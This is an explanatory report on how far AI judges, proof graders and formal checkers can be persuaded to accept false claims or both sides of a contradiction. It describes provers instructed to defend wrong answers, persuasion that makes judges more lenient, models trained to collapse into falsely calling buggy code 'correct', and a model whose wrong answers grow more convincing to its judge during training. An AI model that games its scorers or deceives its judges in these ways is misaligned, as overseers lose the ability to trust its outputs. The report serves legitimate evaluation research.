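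Averaging the judge's probabilities from the two consultancies on each question, and choosing the answer with the higher average, raised accuracy from 68% to 72%. This forces a choice between the answers using two separate sessions, which helps when the judge accepts or rejects both but gives the right one a higher probability. The gain was small, so the judge's confidence was often a poor guide to which of its two verdicts was wrong.

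### A prover told to defend the wrong answer

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested deliberate deception with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the prover, their name for the advocate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions from GPQA. They gave the prover the right answer but told it to choose a plausible wrong option and defend it. In each of up to 12 rounds, the judge could accept the argument, reject it, or challenge its weakest part. The judge was not told about the deception.

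The judge accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). In another 198 runs, Zhang and colleagues also told the prover that the judge was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. The judge then accepted 18 wrong answers (9.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The stress test covered only the false member of each pair, so it gives f but not t or D. Because D can't exceed f, this judge would have accepted both sides in at most about 9% of these runs, even if another advocate had argued every true answer perfectly. That is much better than the 2024 judges did, but a judge that rejected everything would have scored 0%.

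Zhang and colleagues caution that the two rates apply to two particular deceptive strategies and do not bound what every prover could achieve. The prover wrote its arguments in response to an instruction and could not try several and keep the best. Four of the 396 runs ended because the prover's replies were unreadable, and the study counted these as rejections. Leaving them out changes the rates by less than 0.1 points.

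The same study has evidence on whether the judge accepts true claims. In separate runs, the prover gave its own answer and defended it. The table shows how often the judge accepted that initial answer without the prover changing it. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very difficult questions from many fields.

| Questions | Prover and judge | True answers accepted | False answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
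| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 (67%) | 7 of 47 (15%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini | 83 of 153 (54%) | 2 of 45 (4%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 (25%) | 134 of 417 (32%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 (73%) | 110 of 298 (37%) |

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 15% of Sonnet's honest mistakes, compared with 6% to 9% of its deliberate lies. With only 47 mistakes, the gap may be chance, but it could plausibly reflect question difficulty. The lies covered all 198 questions, including easy ones on which Haiku could spot them, while the mistakes came only from questions that were too hard for Sonnet. Sonnet may also have argued better for its mistakes because it had judged those answers correct.

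Haiku's results on the harder exam are more worrying because it accepted false answers slightly more often than true ones, though this difference could also be due to chance. If a judge is no more likely to accept true answers than false ones, its acceptance is not evidence that an answer is true. Haiku's good score on the deception test gave no sign of this problem, because those questions were easier.

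For each question in the table, the judge reviewed only one answer, and the true and false answers came from different questions. The figures therefore estimate t and f on questions of different difficulty, and they can't show whether a judge would have accepted two contradictory answers to the same question.

### Plausible explanations of pictures

An advocate can win a judge over without being deceptive or even noticeably persuasive. In October 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* with 14 models that can judge answers about images. The judge saw an image (a medical scan, chart or photograph), a question and one proposed answer, and rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". It then saw the same answer with an explanation. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini wrote the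 answers and explanations, and 96 of the 180 answers were wrong.

Without explanations, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% after reading a plain justification and 28.6% after reading the reasoning that had produced the answer. Arguments written with one of 41 persuasion techniques worked no better than plain justifications, with a rejection rate of 29.9%. Three models, two of them also judges in the study, rated how rhetorical each technique's arguments were, and these ratings did not correlate with how much a technique lowered the rejection rate. Threats and dense factual arguments lowered it by about the same amount.

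With a plain justification, the judges also rejected right answers less often, 12.6% of the time instead of 23.3%. In the terms used here, t rose from 76.7% to 87.4% and f from 57.6% to 70.3%, so the truth advantage fell only from 19 points to 17.

Cai and colleagues analysed the change with signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception. It separates how well a judge can tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination) from how little evidence it needs before it accepts an answer (leniency).

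The theory supposes that each answer gives the judge some impression of correctness, which varies from answer to answer. Right answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, discrimination is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The judge accepts any answer whose impression exceeds a cut-off, called the criterion, so a lower criterion means a more lenient judge. With z as the function that converts a share of the bell curve into a distance from its centre, the two quantities are:

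discrimination = z(t) − z(f)

criterion = −½ [ z(t) + z(f) ]

Without explanations, the average rates give z(0.767) = 0.73 and z(0.576) = 0.19, so discrimination is 0.54 and the criterion is −0.46. With plain justifications, discrimination is 0.61 and the criterion is −0.84. The justifications made the judges much more lenient but hardly changed their ability to tell right from wrong. When Cai and colleagues did the calculation for each judge separately, the criterion shifted by −0.39 on average, and the average change in discrimination was too small to distinguish from zero.

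In these results, the truth advantage fell slightly while discrimination rose slightly, because the two measures respond differently to leniency. As a judge becomes more lenient, t approaches 100% and can rise little further, while f can keep rising. The truth advantage can therefore shrink even if discrimination stays the same. The truth advantage is more practical for a developer deciding whether to trust a judge's acceptances. Discrimination is better for finding the cause of wrong acceptances, since a stricter cut-off might fix leniency but not an inability to tell right from wrong.

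In control conditions, generic text that could accompany any answer made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from a different question made them much stricter. The judges were therefore responding to apparent support for the particular answer, not just to having more text.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasion. On an extra set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly when asked directly, but persuasive arguments still lowered the rate at which they rejected deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered all 70 correctly, but its rejection rate still fell by 6 points.

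Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions in the main experiment, as both rejected more wrong answers after reading explanations. Luna did so because it became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but explanations misled it in another experiment with different images.

That further experiment is the most useful for claim pairs. Cai and colleagues had twelve judges assess 240 proposed answers to 120 questions about objects in photographs. Half the answers were right. These numbers suggest that each question had one right and one wrong answer, and if so, the limits on D given above apply. The percentages below are averages over the judges, and the last column is calculated from t and f.

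| What came with the answer | t | f | Truth advantage | Both answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3 | 27.0 | 59.3 | 13.3 to 27.0 |
| Persuasive argument | 93.9 | 38.6 | 55.3 | 32.5 to 38.6 |
| Plain justification | 96.0 | 42.5 | 53.5 | 38.5 to 42.5 |
| Plain justification and red box | 96.4 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 46.1 to 49.7 |

The limits are close together when t is near 100%, because a judge that accepts nearly every right answer must also have accepted the right answer in most pairs where it accepted the wrong one. When each answer came with a plain justification, the judge accepted both answers in around 40% of pairs, compared with at most 27% when the answers had no justification.

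The red box in the last row surrounded whichever object the proposed answer named, even if the answer was wrong. Like a pixel in the digit game, a box around a real object lets the advocate direct the judge's attention to the evidence it chooses without making a false statement.

These rates probably understate what a prompted advocate could achieve. The figure for persuasive arguments is an average over all 41 techniques, and different techniques worked on different judges. An advocate who could try them all on a judge and submit the best would do better than the average.

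Cai and colleagues also tried five sets of instructions meant to make judges more careful on ten of the judges. Telling them to decide conservatively worked best, raising their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter relative to persuasive arguments alone. Having them answer the question before judging raised it by 13%. The benefit depended heavily on the judge. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate by almost 23 points but lowered InternVL3.5 8B's by one, so testers would have to check such an instruction separately for each judge.

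### Legal judges and the better advocate

Some questions have no agreed answer, so nobody can calculate t or f. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, the 2026 study of legal cases mentioned earlier, used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In every appeal, at least one of the real judges had dissented. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides, and 20 judge configurations decided the cases. In each session, a judge read one argument for each party, written by different models, and named the party that should win.

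The study defines a judge's persuadability by how far the advocates' success departs from an even split. If two advocates meet in n sessions and win m₁ and m₂ of them,

persuadability = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

Because the advocates argue for randomly chosen parties, a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 0. The score would be 0.25 if one advocate won 75% of the sessions and 0.5 if it won all of them.

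Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. For the most unevenly matched pair, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41. The most persuadable judge, a version of DeepSeek's chat model, sided with the stronger advocate in over 90% of those sessions. Versions of Gemini 3 Pro were among the less persuadable judges, at 66% to 73%.

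The study tested both sides of every case, but the judge always heard both advocates and had to choose one, so it couldn't accept both sides in a single session. It can still contradict itself across sessions if the advocates swap parties. If the judge favours the tenant when GPT-5.1 argues for the tenant, and the landlord when GPT-5.1 argues for the landlord, it has endorsed both sides of the same case.

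The scores give a minimum rate for this reversal. If the stronger advocate wins a share w of its sessions, split evenly between the parties, then it must win from both sides at least 2w − 1 of the time, which is twice the persuadability score. For the pair with the greatest difference, the minimum is 26% for the least persuadable judge and 81% for the most persuadable one. (These may be slightly too high, because picking the largest of several scores tends to pick one that chance has inflated.)

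A reversal isn't always a fault, since a judge in a real court may properly decide against a party whose advocate missed the best point. In half of the trials, the study therefore gave the advocates a summary of the arguments made in the original case. If weak advocates had lost mainly because they missed important points, the summary should have closed much of the gap. Most judges' scores changed little, which suggests that presentation mattered as well as substance.

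A low persuadability score isn't always good, because a judge that decides at random, or always prefers the argument it reads first, would also score near 0. The study's additional trials provide evidence that at least some models may score low because they can't tell strong arguments from weak ones.

### Are true claims easier to argue?

AI advocates usually find it easier to persuade a judge of the right answer than the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues rated five AI debaters with Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players, and gave each debater one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one. All five had a higher rating when they argued for the right answer. The advantage was clearest on questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. However, these ratings come from debates, where a debater arguing for the wrong answer faced an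 opponent who helped the judge by arguing for the right one.

The evidence from humans is less systematic. Irving and colleagues built a website where people play a version of the pixel game, arguing over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Each player may talk to the judge, draw rectangles and reveal a single pixel. In their example, an honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar replies that the green is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to the judge if the players knew the game.

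The liar struggles in this example because the opponent knows where to look and asks about the missing grass. A lone human advocate faces such a question only if the judge thinks of it. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues in which both the consultants and the judges were human. Many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

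People reading AI explanations can make a mistake similar to the multimodal judges'. In a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, also cited by Zhang and colleagues, explanations written by language models made people work faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

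## Do proof checkers accept proofs of false statements?

A formal proof checker accepts a proof of a false statement only if the checker has a bug or somebody has given it a false axiom, and both are rare. Language models that grade written proofs accept proofs of false statements much more easily. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had seven models grade attempts to prove a false statement in algebra, and nearly all the models gave 0.9 out of 1.

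Mathematics supplies the cleanest claim pairs, because nobody has to agree first on what "best" or "safe" means.

### Why one contradiction ruins a formal checker

Suppose a formal checker has accepted a proof of P and a proof of not-P. Let Q be any other statement, such as "7 is even". The checker must then accept this proof of Q:

1. P, which it has already accepted.
2. Not-P, which it has also accepted.
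3. P or Q. This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement needs only one true side.
4. Q. This follows from line 3, because line 2 rules out P.

Q can be any statement, so the checker now accepts a proof of every statement in its language. Logicians call this explosion. Paraconsistent logics usually avoid it by rejecting the step in line 4, but the common proof assistants don't use these logics.

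In Lean, "not-P" means that a proof of P would yield a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. If Lean accepts proofs of both P and not-P, combining them gives a proof of False, and a basic rule then allows any statement to be proved. People who look for bugs in proof assistants usually try to prove False, which amounts to looking for a statement that the checker accepts along with its negation.

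The judge that accepted both claims in 30 of 200 pairs made at least 30 errors, but those errors don't force it to accept any other claim, because a learned scorer doesn't derive consequences from its own verdicts. However, if a system stores accepted claims and lets later arguments cite them, an advocate who gets both P and not-P into the store can argue for any conclusion in four lines, each of which a careful judge would accept.

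### What a small kernel guarantees

Lean and Rocq (called Coq until 2025) are large programs that help people and AI models write proofs. They search for steps, fill in details and simplify formulas, and any of that software may have bugs. But each also contains a much smaller program, the kernel, which checks the finished proof step by step against the rules of the logic. If a bug elsewhere produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. Users therefore have to trust the kernel, but not the proof's author or the software that helped write it.

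Unlike with the judges in the previous experiments, good prose and well-chosen evidence therefore don't affect whether a kernel accepts a proof. An advocate for a false claim can succeed only by exploiting a fault in the kernel or by getting the user to accept a false assumption.

The guarantee also depends on the rules and axioms in use, because the kernel shows only that a statement follows from them. Users may add their own axioms, and a single false one is enough to make every statement provable. Lean also has a placeholder that stands in for any missing proof. Lean displays a warning when a proof uses the placeholder, and it can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a tester should read that list before counting a proof as accepted.

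Kernels do have bugs, and Coq's developers keep a public list of the critical ones. In 2015, Maxime Dénès and Pierre-Marie Pédrot found one involving a fast evaluator that the kernel used for long calculations. In Coq, a user can define a type of data by listing the forms its values may take. If a type had more than 256 forms, the fast evaluator could confuse one form with another. A simple function that tests for one form returned "true" under ordinary evaluation and "false" under fast evaluation. The kernel accepted both results as theorems, which was enough to prove False. The developers corrected the evaluator, and later versions reject the proof.

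Few people define a type with more than 256 forms, so the bug probably did little harm to ordinary mathematics. But an advocate optimised against the checker would benefit from finding bugs like this in rarely used features. One defence is to run finished proofs through a second checker, written independently by other people, so that a false proof would need to exploit a fault in both.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

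The kernel also doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone thinking of school algebra might write "a − b + b = a" for natural numbers, but this is false in Lean because 3 − 5 + 5 = 5. The kernel will correctly accept a proof of its negation, and a reader who sees only the verdict could wrongly conclude that the identity fails in ordinary algebra.

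Impossible conditions are harder to notice. The statements "if n is an even prime greater than 2, then n + 1 is a square" and "if n is an even prime greater than 2, then n + 1 is not a square" are both true, because no even prime is greater than 2. A kernel will correctly accept proofs of both. They look like a claim pair, but the negation of the first is "there is an even prime n greater than 2 for which n + 1 is not a square", which nobody can prove.

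Double acceptance can therefore also expose a fault in the formal statement rather than in the scorer. A tester who suspects that a statement has contradictory conditions can ask for a proof of the conclusion under those conditions and a proof of its negation under the same conditions. If the kernel accepts both, either nothing satisfies the conditions or the kernel is unsound, and the first is far more likely.

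### How often judges pass flawed proofs

Most proofs are still written in ordinary prose, and language models increasingly grade them. In February 2026, Gonzalez and colleagues published a test of these graders using 272 advanced undergraduate and early graduate problems. Five models attempted every problem, producing more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts with PhD-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or more counting as a pass, and passed 67.7% of them. Seven model judges then marked the same proofs.

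Nearly all the problems ask for proofs of true statements, so a judge that passes a flawed proof has usually still endorsed a true claim, and these results don't show how often judges accept false ones. But any proof of a false statement must contain an error, so a judge that misses errors can't be sound.

The table gives both kinds of error. "Flawed" and "good" mean that the experts failed or passed the proof.

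| Judge | Flawed proofs passed | Good proofs failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 34.4% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 16.1% |
| Grok 4 | 39.4% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 41.1% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.5% | 7.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 Max | 59.5% | 6.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.1% | 3.4% |

In these runs the judges followed a stricter rubric than the experts, one that penalised advanced theorems used without derivation, so some of the failed good proofs reflect the rules rather than the judges. Under the experts' own rubric, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and 74.1% of all proofs. Those figures fix its other error rate, h, since

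0.741 = 0.677 × (1 − h) + 0.323 × 0.380,

which gives h of about 9%. The most reliable judge in the study was therefore about four times as likely to pass a flawed proof as to fail a good one.

Llama 4 Maverick looks by far the worst, mostly because it is lenient. Cai and colleagues' measure of discrimination, z(t) − z(f), also works for proofs if t is the share of good proofs passed and f is the share of flawed proofs passed. Llama scores 1.24, DeepSeek-V3 1.37 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best, 1.65. So Llama was only slightly worse than DeepSeek-V3 at telling good proofs from flawed ones, although it passed twice as many of the flawed ones. The same caution about the rubric applies to these scores.

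The direction of the errors also depended on the subject, which an overall average hides. In combinatorics, Llama's marks were on average 0.36 above the experts' and Qwen's 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked about 0.15 below the experts, probably because they deducted marks when routine steps were not spelled out and the experts did not.

Dense notation may have contributed. Qwen and Llama tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical formatting, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.16. These correlations are weak, and the measure doesn't distinguish proofs that needed the notation from those that only looked impressive. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

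### What happened with the false statements

A few of the 272 problems asked for proofs of false statements. The clearest case is the algebra problem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's attempted proof claimed that the polynomials in two variables x and y form a principal ideal domain, a system in which every ideal consists of the multiples of a single element. They are a standard textbook counterexample, because the polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that includes both x and y, and no single member of that ideal has both as multiples. An expert gave the proof 0. Another attempt, by o3-deep-research, got 0.25 because its working showed that the statement was false, although the model did not identify this. Nearly all the judges gave 0.9, a pass, and GPT-5.2 Pro described the argument it had read as "mathematically sound and well-structured".

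A second problem concerns minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect every point in a network with the lowest total weight. The task is to prove that a network has only one such tree exactly when two listed properties hold, but one direction of this claim is false. DeepSeek-V3 gave 0.75 to a solution with a valid counterexample, on the stated grounds that it refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.9 and deducted the remaining 0.1 for a similar reason, though it wrote that the solver understood the problem better than the person who set it.

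Gonzalez and colleagues present these marks as judges penalising the truth, but the DeepSeek-V3 example is less clear. The solution it marked also included the claim that the second property alone is equivalent to having one tree, which the judge accepted. GPT-5 Pro made the same claim in its attempt, and a human expert called it "a wrong fact" and gave the attempt 0.25. If this was the attempt that DeepSeek-V3 marked, as the descriptions suggest, the judge gave too high a mark overall and deducted marks for the part that was right. The judge's stated reason for the deduction is still troubling, because a grader that deducts marks for a refutation favours models that prove whatever they are told to prove.

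A third problem was to construct a symmetrical Venn diagram from identical convex polygons. According to the study, a 1975 theorem rules this out for six or more sets. Llama 4 Maverick gave 0.9 to an invented construction, and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave 0.5 to an attempt while stating that the diagram could not exist. A human expert also gave 0.75 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's construction, while noting in the same comment that a known result seemed to make it impossible.

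A combinatorics problem is also false as worded. It asks for a proof that a certain alternating sum equals the number of orderings of 1 to n that alternately rise and fall. For n = 2 the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but at least one such ordering exists. For this problem, the rubric included a warning to graders that the sum is zero for even n, and it allowed full marks only for handling this properly.

That rubric suggests one cause of the bad marks elsewhere. The judges were told to grade "EXCLUSIVELY on the rubric". If the rubric assumes that a theorem is true, it rewards apparent proofs, and a judge that follows the instruction has nowhere to record that the theorem is false. The judges also had to give a mark before explaining it. This can't be the whole explanation, because in runs where judges could write a critique, they often identified a serious flaw and passed the proof anyway.

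These cases come from a handful of problems that the study picked out for discussion, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Also, no judge graded the best case for both a statement and its negation. But the cases show that some of the strongest judges of early 2026 could accept a proof of a false theorem when nobody had tried to deceive them.

*BrokenMath* (2025) tested models as provers rather than graders. It altered competition problems so that the statements became false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model tested but now an old one, went along with the false statement 29% of the time. The figure doesn't measure how often a grader would accept the resulting proofs, but it does suggest that graders will encounter proofs of false statements even when nobody has assigned an advocate to write them.

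### Marking with and without a scheme

Judges are much less lenient when they have a marking scheme. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with 435 proofs by three models of that year. Experts marked each proof from 0 to 7. Six judges then marked the proofs with four different amounts of help. The table shows how many points, on average, each judge's marks were above or below the experts'.

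| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge was too generous without a marking scheme or a correct solution to compare against. The scheme made more difference than the solution, perhaps because it lists the steps a proof must contain, while a judge given only a solution has to work them out. Adding the solution to the scheme raised the average mark of all six judges.

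Average bias is a weaker measure than two separate error rates because errors in opposite directions cancel out. With both kinds of help, o3's average bias was almost zero, but its marks were still off by 0.96 points on average.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested newer judges on harder material. They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, such as a lemma applied without justification. They intended each error to lose the solution a definite number of points. Two experts independently marked the 48 flawed solutions. The study covered 20 models, 14 of them in its main comparison.

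Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two graders' disagreements with those expected by chance:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

The measure weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a mark four points off counts sixteen times as much as a mark one point off. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two experts scored 0.76 against each other. No judge in the main comparison reached 0.70 when given a marking scheme and a reference solution, and the best score with neither was 0.53.

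Most of the errors were again on the generous side. Even with full help, Kimi K2.5 marked 2.2 points too high on average in single attempts, Qwen3.5-27B 1.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 1.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked 0.7 too low. In a separate comparison without its reasoning mode, Qwen3.5-27B marked 1.5 points too high with full help and 3.4 too low without it, so leniency can depend on the help a judge gets and can't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

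Ospanov and colleagues tried a remedy that resembles a claim-pair test. A model writes a defence of each possible mark from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair a defence is, and a selection rule chooses which mark to examine next, favouring marks whose defences have scored well and marks that have had few trials. At most one of the eight marks can be right, so the model argues for incompatible conclusions and chooses between them. Compared with taking the most common of 16 ordinary marks, this method raised kappa on the same 48 solutions from 0.45 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.28 to 0.35 for Kimi K2.5. Kimi's average bias fell from 2.15 points to 0.20. But the method forces a choice, so the final mark doesn't show whether the model found the defences of two different marks convincing.

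Marking schemes are much less useful for testing pairs of contradictory claims. Nobody can write an honest scheme for proving a false theorem, and a scheme written by someone who believes the theorem would reward the wrong answer. A test that gives a judge both sides of a mathematical question must therefore either include a general scheme for finding errors or use no scheme, the condition in which these judges did worst.

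### When a checker can confirm either answer

For some questions, a program can check evidence for either answer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies one such task in Datalog, a simple language of facts and if-then rules. The model has to say whether a goal can be derived from the given facts. If it can, a derivation proves this. If it can't, the model can list everything that is derivable, and a program can check that applying the rules adds nothing to the list and that the goal is not on it. The checker can never certify both answers to the same question.

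Computer code is less symmetrical, because one failing input shows that a program has a bug, but passing tests don't show that it is correct. It may still fail on an untested input. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with a reward of b whenever the model says "correct", with no evidence required, and r when it says "buggy" and gives an input that exposes a bug. If the input doesn't expose a bug, the model gets no reward.

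On a buggy program, this reward rule rewards both contradictory claims, even though the checker never certifies a false bug. The model receives b for falsely saying "correct" or r for finding a bug. If its attempts to find a bug succeed with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. Saying "correct" always earns b, so the false claim has the higher average reward whenever b is greater than pr.

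The table shows the results of training a 3-billion-parameter model for 100 steps at different values of pr/b. Each row after the first is a single run.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At 0.95 the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps. By the simple comparison it should have stayed honest at 1.25, but its bug reporting also fell to zero there before partly recovering. This happened because "correct" is the right answer for half of the programs, and training on those makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on the buggy ones too. Honesty therefore rises at first only if pr/b exceeds 1 by enough to offset this pull. The margin needed shrinks as the model settles its answers on the correct programs. Rewarding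 bug reports too heavily has the opposite effect, and at 3.00 the model called more than half of the correct programs buggy.

The researchers tested two rewards in Datalog. When they rewarded unproved claims that a goal was derivable, with pr/b at 0.80, within 60 steps the model had stopped calling any goal underivable. When they rewarded only valid certificates, for either verdict, the model correctly called 90% to 99.5% of underivable goals underivable throughout training. So where both answers have certificates, the simplest protection is to reward an answer only when it comes with a valid certificate.

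A checker gives some protection even without that rule. Suppose an unproved "derivable" gets a reward of u, an unproved "underivable" gets v, and either verdict gets more with a valid certificate. The values u and v can't depend on whether the verdict is true, because the checker can't determine that without a proof. Someone who tries to show that a goal is underivable gets at least v, so bluffing "derivable" can get more only if u is greater than v. By the same reasoning, bluffing "underivable" can get more only if v is greater than u. Both can't be true, so this kind of reward can favour bluffing for at most one of the two verdicts.

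Checking also helped models get better at writing valid certificates, which eventually gave honesty the higher expected reward. At a pr/b of 0.95 on the easier Datalog task, honesty dipped in all four runs under the real checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Bottman and Oblomkov also ran a control that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four control runs collapsed.

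The models that collapsed still distinguished derivable goals from underivable ones internally. A simple classifier, fitted to the model's internal activity before training, still ranked a derivable goal above an underivable one in 92% to 99% of comparisons. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and the runs lasted no more than 200 steps, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to large systems.

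### Formalising the statement instead of judging the proof

One response to lenient judges is to replace them with a formal proof checker. A person or model translates only the theorem into a formal language, another model searches for a proof in that language, and the checker's kernel verifies the proof. People then need to judge only the statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof, which may run to thousands of lines that nobody reads.

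Formal statements are especially useful for claim pairs. The negation of a formal statement P is "not P", which avoids the mistakes with "all", "and" and hidden presuppositions that make pairs hard to write in ordinary language. The checker would accept a false claim only if its kernel had a fault or an axiom was bad. If it accepts both sides of an intended pair, the most likely cause is a mistake in translating the claims into formal statements. Formal statements also make small cases easy to check, and trying n = 2 would have exposed the false combinatorics problem above.

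Gonzalez and colleagues considered using Lean for their benchmark but decided against it. Models at the time often failed to write formal proofs at this level, so the benchmark would have partly measured skill with Lean. That problem should shrink as models improve. A model may also prove a formal statement that is weaker than the intended one, or different from it, and it takes an expert to notice. This problem is harder to remove, because somebody has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the English one. If a language model does the judging, it can be too lenient, which is what formal checking was meant to prevent. However, it only has to compare the two statements rather than follow a long argument.

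Formal checking also loses some completeness. A checker rejects a true theorem if nobody can find a formal proof, even when mathematicians find the informal argument convincing, so it may accept neither side of a pair that a prose judge would settle. The method covers only claims that a formal language can express, so a checker could confirm that a drug trial's figures add up but not that the patients had fewer migraines.

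## What happens when a model is trained against the scorer, and does an opponent help?

Training a model against a scorer can make its wrong answers more convincing without making more of them right. In one experiment with school maths problems, a model trained on its own verdicts ended up passing 94% of its answers, although only 20% were correct. In a Google DeepMind experiment, adding an opponent that attacks each answer reduced this problem, but the opponent also learned to exploit the judge.

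### Why training is the severest version of the test

A model trained against a scorer is the strongest kind of advocate, because training can continue until it finds what scores well. If a feature raises an answer's score whether or not the answer is right, training makes that feature more common.

In an invented example, a judge accepts plainly argued true claims 60% of the time and plainly argued false ones 50% of the time, and a confident tone adds 35 points to either figure. A model trained against this judge gains 10 points by being right and 35 by changing its tone, so it will probably learn the tone first. The judge then accepts true claims 95% of the time (t) and false ones 85% of the time (f). True claims still have a 10-point advantage, but the share of claim pairs in which the judge accepts both sides (D) is at least t + f − 1, and that minimum has risen from 10% to 80%.

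There is some evidence that models learn to persuade a judge more easily than they learn the subject. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using an answer key as the reward in one run and a judge's verdicts in others. When trained with the key, the model earned much less reward on new problems than on those it had practised, but the difference was small when it was trained with the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are similar across problems, while mathematical skill is more specific. They did not test opposite answers to the same problem, but a trick that works on nearly every problem probably works for either answer.

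The extreme case is a judge that ignores content. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) cites 2025 work in which strong judges accepted answers with no real content. A judge that does this for any question will accept both sides of a contradiction.

Training experiments rarely run the claim-pair test, because the model chooses which answer to give. They mostly report f, the rate at which the judge accepts wrong answers, and sometimes t.

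### A hidden answer key

In Zhou's main experiment, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each maths problem and judged them itself, without a reference answer. Training then made it more likely to write answers like those it had accepted and less likely to write answers like those it had rejected. Zhou used an answer key, which the model never saw, only to count the correct answers.

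On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the answer key instead of satisfying the judge. The gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, and accuracy rose by three points. Using the judge's verdicts as the reward therefore caused the gap to widen, not the training method.

Zhou also showed the answers to other judges not used in training. The table gives percentages before and after training, from the most conservative of three runs.

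| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1 → 90.6 | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 27.0 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 → 55.2 | 31.1 → 8.6 |

Adding the two columns gives t. For Qwen3-4B, t was 96.4% before training and 96.5% after, so the loss of truth advantage came entirely from accepting more wrong answers. If the judge accepted right answers to the same questions at that rate, it would accept both a right and a wrong answer to at least 87% of them after training. Zhou did not test this, and the right answers probably came from easier questions. For Llama, t also fell, from 75% to 65%, which accounts for part of the loss.

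Requiring several judges to agree helped less than hoped because their mistakes overlapped. When Zhou used unanimous approval from three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger judge that was not part of the reward also accepted a larger share of wrong answers.

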